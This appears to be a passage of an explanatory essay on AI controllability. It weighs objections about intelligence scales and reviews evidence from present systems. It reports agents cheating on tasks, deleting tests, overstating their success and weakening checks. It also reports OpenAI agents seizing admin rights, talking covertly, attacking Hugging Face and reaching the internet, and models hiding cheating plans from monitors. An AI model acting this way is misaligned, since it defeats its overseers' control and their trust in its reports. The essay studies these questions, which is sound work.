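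The timing also changes if the abilities arrive independently. Suppose each of the five is equally likely to pass the human level at any moment in the next ten years. If all five arrive together, the average wait is five years. If they arrive independently, the first arrives after an average of one year and eight months, and the last after eight years and four months. People would face some danger much sooner, but they would have more than six years on average to learn from the early abilities before AI had all five.

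A commenter on the post about intelligence scales concluded that uneven abilities might prevent a runaway AI, because an AI with them would occasionally make serious errors of judgement. This is plausible if one system has to do everything, but less so if it can get help from people or other AIs with what it does badly.

### Savants and the people who use them

Sotos argues that people should worry less about superintelligence than about the narrow systems he calls savants. A savant needs no general ability, because the person using it supplies whatever it lacks. Someone who wants to start a pandemic can already plan, hire staff and deceive suppliers, and might need software only for the biology. Sotos points out that every danger from a hostile superintelligence is preceded by a similar danger from a hostile person using a savant.

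He reasons that savants must come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel in virtually all domains, including biology. But if abilities always rose together, AI could come to excel at biology at the same time as everything else. The argument for an earlier period of danger therefore assumes uneven progress.

Sotos also tries to calculate how much a superintelligence would add to the risk. If *N* people or machines could each end civilisation, and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year, the median time until one of them does is:

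ln 0.5 / (*N* ln(1 − *P*))

With 3,000 molecular biologists and a probability of one in a million per year for each, the median time is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence no more dangerous than one biologist shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

These losses are small because the machine is assumed to be about as dangerous as one person. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which he equates to about 50,000 biologists. Adding it to the original 3,000 would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. But he argues that the world is more likely to have tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills, and to have them sooner, than software with the goal of killing everyone. He counts about 180,000 authors with at least five papers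 involving genetic techniques. If all of them could end civilisation, the median would be under four years, and adding the same superintelligence would reduce it only to about three.

The probabilities are guesses, and someone who has written papers on genetics can't necessarily engineer a pandemic. But the formula shows that the importance of superintelligence depends on how much danger people create without it. Sotos proposes securing the laboratories, weapons and power grids that any attacker would need, which would help against both kinds of attacker. This doesn't mainly address loss of control, though, because a person who misuses a savant has full control of it, and that control endangers everyone else.

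#### When savants work together

Schneider uses "savant" more broadly than Sotos, to include chatbots with a wide range of abilities and some striking weaknesses. Schneider calls an AI "hyperintelligent" if it is either a savant or a superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who reject the single scale, think hyperintelligence of this kind is much more likely than a machine that beats people at virtually everything.

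Schneider also rejects the single scale but still expects AI to be hard to control. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2026), she argues that AI systems will connect with people, cloud platforms and everyday devices in networks that pursue their own goals. In an interview with Big Think, she says the danger is less that one model will go rogue than that many models will train each other and collude in unexpected ways.

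AI systems with uneven abilities could make up for each other's weaknesses by working together. Suppose one is superhuman at hacking, another at persuasion and a third at planning, and each is worse than people at the other two. Together they would outperform people at all three if they could assign each task to the right system. However, they may lack the ability to divide up work this way, and people could monitor the messages they send each other.

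### Where each objection applies

In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another page from their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares list the claims their argument needs: that superintelligent machines would pursue ends, that these would not be the ends anyone intended, that the machines would achieve them better by taking resources people need to live, and that the machines could build their own infrastructure. None of these claims mentions an amount of intelligence, although the last depends heavily on ability.

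Davis's main disagreement with Bostrom was about ethics, not the scale. Davis thought ethics would be among the easier problems in AI, because a machine that manipulates people needs to understand what they consider moral. He proposed choosing a group of admirable people who are now dead and ordering the AI to do nothing that most of them would seriously have disapproved of. MIRI answered that an AI could understand morality without becoming moral. If Davis is right, people could keep control of a superintelligence even if intelligence were a single quantity with no upper limit.

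The main objections bear on different steps of the control argument:

| Objection | Step in dispute | What changes if the objection is right |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is many abilities | AI surpasses people at planning, persuasion, research and hacking | These abilities may arrive years apart, and some may never arrive |
| Intelligence has no unit | The date of that step | Forecasters have to predict particular tasks |
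| Ethics is easy to teach | AI has goals its developers did not intend | Developers can correct the goals in time |
| Useful power isn't always worth seeking | AI seeks resources and continued operation | Some capable systems accept being switched off |
| People can understand any idea | People cannot check the AI's work | Checking is possible, given enough time |
| Experiments and construction are slow | Attempts to correct or stop the AI fail | People have longer to act |
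| Institutions can withhold power | Attempts to correct or stop the AI fail | A clever system still lacks the means to resist |

A critic needs to refute only one step to defeat the argument, but the objection that intelligence is many abilities doesn't refute the first step. It means that planning, persuasion, research and hacking each need a separate forecast, and AI could still surpass people at all four.

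If the same objection is right, an AI's work is also harder to check. People find it natural to trust or distrust a colleague's work as a whole, because human abilities tend to go together. But an AI that miscounts the mugs in a photograph may write code that no human reviewer can follow, so its obvious mistakes are little help in deciding where to watch it most closely.

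## What present AI systems show about control

If AI gets harder to control as it becomes more capable, the newest models should misbehave more than older ones, or in ways harder to detect and stop. Researchers have measured cheating, also called reward hacking, more than any other misbehaviour. An AI cheats when it passes the check on its work without doing the work properly, for example by deleting a test that a program keeps failing instead of repairing the program. A model can cheat without escaping control, so evidence of people trying and failing to stop an AI matters as much as the cheating rates.

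### Which models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It shows how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

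| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors"), OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 also have the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index, so more capable models don't always cheat more. The large differences in cheating between Google DeepMind's three models suggest that cheating depends a lot on how a company trains each model.

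Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined in hacking tests in July 2026. The Chinese news site ifeng reported in *最新安全评估报告* (2026) ("Latest safety evaluation report") that cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. AISI concluded that cheating depends largely on training methods and not on capability alone.

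Earlier studies disagree about whether capable models cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, cites two that found they generally do, although OpenAI's models were an exception in one and Anthropic's in the other. A third study found the opposite.

Rogero sees a clearer trend in how models cheat. An early program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and 16 failures. To succeed, Claude also had to find the encrypted answers and decode them, whereas the boat-racing program had stumbled on a flaw in the scoring.

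Rare cheating can also do more damage if the model is more capable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the harm could grow even if the cheating rate stays the same. If a new model cheated a tenth as often as the old one, but each case did a hundred times as much damage, the total damage would be ten times greater. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's test, but it also broke into the most difficult simulated company network that AISI had built. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the public version's safeguards against hacking.

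### From tests to ordinary work

Even a cheating rate of 0.8% matters when companies give agents many tasks. If each task carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one case of cheating in 100 tasks would be 55%. An average can also hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%, but it would be very unreliable for a company whose work resembled that one scenario.

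Real tasks may also be harder than the tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that marks the work. Rogero reports that some models that behaved well on the standard tasks cheated on harder versions. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI and set off a security alert. ifeng reports that it did no damage. Companies tend to give harder work to better models, so a low rate of cheating on today's tasks may not last.

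Testers can only count the cheating they detect. Because human and AI judges can both be unreliable, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts that a program can recognise when a model takes them. This makes the count reliable for planted shortcuts but not for others. AISI calls its rates lower bounds. The American standards agency NIST says its figures show what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but a model might still work out that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

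One way around that problem is to study real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, used an AI judge to examine 8,600 programming sessions. The judge looked for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work without permission. One agent announced that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't get to work.

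| Severe misbehaviour | Public collection of sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating success | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Weakening checks | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The gap shows that a rate measured in one workplace may be badly wrong for another. It doesn't show that Transluce supervised its agents better, because the two collections differ in their users, tasks and mix of models.

Most misbehaviour that users report does little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports and rates about 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people seldom post about an agent that did its job, so the collection can't show how common misbehaviour is.

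But even harmless cheating may be a warning sign. Cawley (2026) quotes that view in a headline in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and Rogero describes an Anthropic experiment that supports it. A model that learned to cheat during training also became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human ratings stopped this in casual conversation but not in more complex tasks, so a tester who only chatted with the model would have thought the problem was solved. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better, though researchers don't fully understand why and the method has known gaps.

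### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently while looking for the answers to a test. By Rogero's account, OpenAI's models had already been exploiting one of the company's internal systems for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator rights. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed. The company removed their access, fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the agents had found another way to communicate, and soon afterwards they reached the internet. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking abilities, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

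On 20 September, a model in training got onto the internet again. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the restrictions and used a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

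OpenAI stopped that training run and, about five days later, paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also stopped them from using tools. The pause ended on 1 October. It was OpenAI's second in three months, and the company expects to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers, and reviews each model before staff can use it and again before releasing it to the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) ("OpenAI announces three-stage safety measures for AI in development") reports that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that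 a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

This is much faster than two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or program gives the order. In September, OpenAI noticed the problem quickly but was slow to stop it. Before the July attack, it had failed to notice the problem for two months, so a faster switch would have helped much less.

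OpenAI now also wants a safety case before each major training run, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe. It had already made such an argument for the September run, but that argument assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes rigorous safety cases as a long-term aim and says they are harder to write for AI than for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. So even if better models cheat less, developers may find it harder to show in advance that these models are safe.

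### Checking work that people could not have done

Keeping control of more capable systems also depends on whether people can check work they couldn't do themselves. Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633, but most could check with pencil and paper that 89 × 97 = 8,633.

Machine-checked proofs use the same advantage on a much larger scale, because a simple program can check every step of a proof, whatever the abilities or goals of the AI that wrote it. People have to understand the statement being proved and trust the checking program, but they don't have to follow the proof.

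This also works for some software, since an AI can write a proof that a program will never do something forbidden, such as delete a protected file. The general limits that Turing and Rice proved don't prevent this, because each proof is about one particular program.

But a proof guarantees only the property it was written to prove. Suppose an AI proves that no input up to a set size can make a program crash with a memory error. The program could still crash on a larger input, fail in another way or not do what its users want. So a person can trust a more capable machine's proof and still be wrong about whether the software is safe, if nobody thought to state the property that mattered.

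Most programming has weaker checks than this. Developers usually run a program on a set of examples, and a model can pass by writing the expected answers into the program. Rogero cites a study by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at programming problems. An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had found a known solution instead of working one out. Those programs passed their tests, but that didn't show the model could solve the problems itself. Rogero expects checking programs, rather than writing them, to become the bottleneck as models improve. Business plans and research proposals are even harder to check, because people may have to wait years to find out whether they were good.

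#### Weak supervisors and strong students

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger student. Nobody had a superintelligence for people to supervise, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used a small AI model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superintelligence. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train the small model on a task, using correct answers.
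2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Train the large model on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

Burns and colleagues then calculated how much of the gap between the supervisor and this best result the student had recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (best result − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that only imitated its supervisor, including its mistakes, would recover none.

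When GPT-4 was trained on language tasks using labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap between the weaker model's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct labels. This rose to nearly 80% when the training also encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answers when it was confident. Large models have already learned a lot before this training begins, so even faulty labels can be enough to show them which task to do.

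The students did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots, so the method worked poorly on a task that is important for alignment. On chess puzzles, large models with the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap.

The experiment also left out some of the difficulty, because the student had no goals of its own and no reason to exploit its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warned that future models might be very good at imitating human errors, and so might learn to output what people believe instead of what is true.

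A July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero cites, suggests that this worry is reasonable. It examined what OpenAI's o3 did when a user's instructions conflicted with what the grading program rewarded. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as its training went on, and a model that does this will learn what its supervisor fails to notice.

More encouragingly, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that GPT-4o could catch a more capable model, o3-mini, cheating by reading the notes it wrote while working. GPT-4o didn't have to solve the problem itself, because o3-mini sometimes wrote its plan to cheat in them. But when the researchers used the monitor's judgements in training, models learned to keep such plans out of their notes and went on cheating. Thaman found an explicit justification in the notes in 72% of cheating episodes and none in the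 rest. Studies generally find that oversight fails more often as the capability gap between the overseer and the model grows.

### Ordinary security failures or early warnings

In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Zack Korman (2026) argues that people have drawn the wrong lesson from these incidents. He discusses an OpenAI agent that got into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, on 18 June. OpenAI told the government 12 weeks later, in an email to Medicare's public inbox. Korman regards this as an ordinary security failure, and argues that people who fear extinction from AI make such failures more likely. He says they imagine a superintelligence that can get past any security measure, so they rely on alignment and neglect security. As an example, he quotes an OpenAI researcher known as Roon, who wrote that in the long run the only answer is to make AI not want to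 do bad things.

The September breach fits Korman's account well. A faulty automatic shutdown is a familiar engineering problem, and OpenAI could have found the fault with a drill. Korman is also right to object when people treat superintelligence as uncontrollable by definition. The July attack fits his account less well. In most engineering problems, nothing is searching for a way around the repair, but OpenAI's agents found a new way to communicate within days of it. Even if every flaw they used was ordinary, agents that keep looking for flaws leave people less time to fix them.

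People who expect institutions to keep control can point out that OpenAI did stop. It gave up about six days of work on its most capable models while racing its rivals, and then strengthened the kinds of safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled before the July attack, is also fairly reassuring. METR found no case in which an agent had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. It judged that agents were far from able to survive a determined effort to shut them down.

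But monitoring works only if companies use it everywhere their agents can act, and OpenAI evidently had not done so before July. OpenAI also chose to pause, which nobody could have counted on. Condon reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, but that President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Rogero draws a more pessimistic conclusion from much the same evidence. When developers close one route to cheating, agents often look for another, and better models find more routes. Nobody has yet found a remedy that is sure to keep working as models improve. OpenAI's August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, partly supports this. It linked growing risks to increasingly capable systems and cited early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its highest risk level for hacking.

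Korman and Rogero could both be right about present systems, which people can still switch off and which still exploit ordinary flaws. They disagree about whether better security will be enough for future ones, and OpenAI's new barriers offer a test. Korman's confidence in security will look justified if OpenAI's strongest models keep attacking the barriers and each generation finds fewer ways through. If each new model still finds more flaws even as engineers keep fixing them, Rogero's pessimism will be harder to dismiss.
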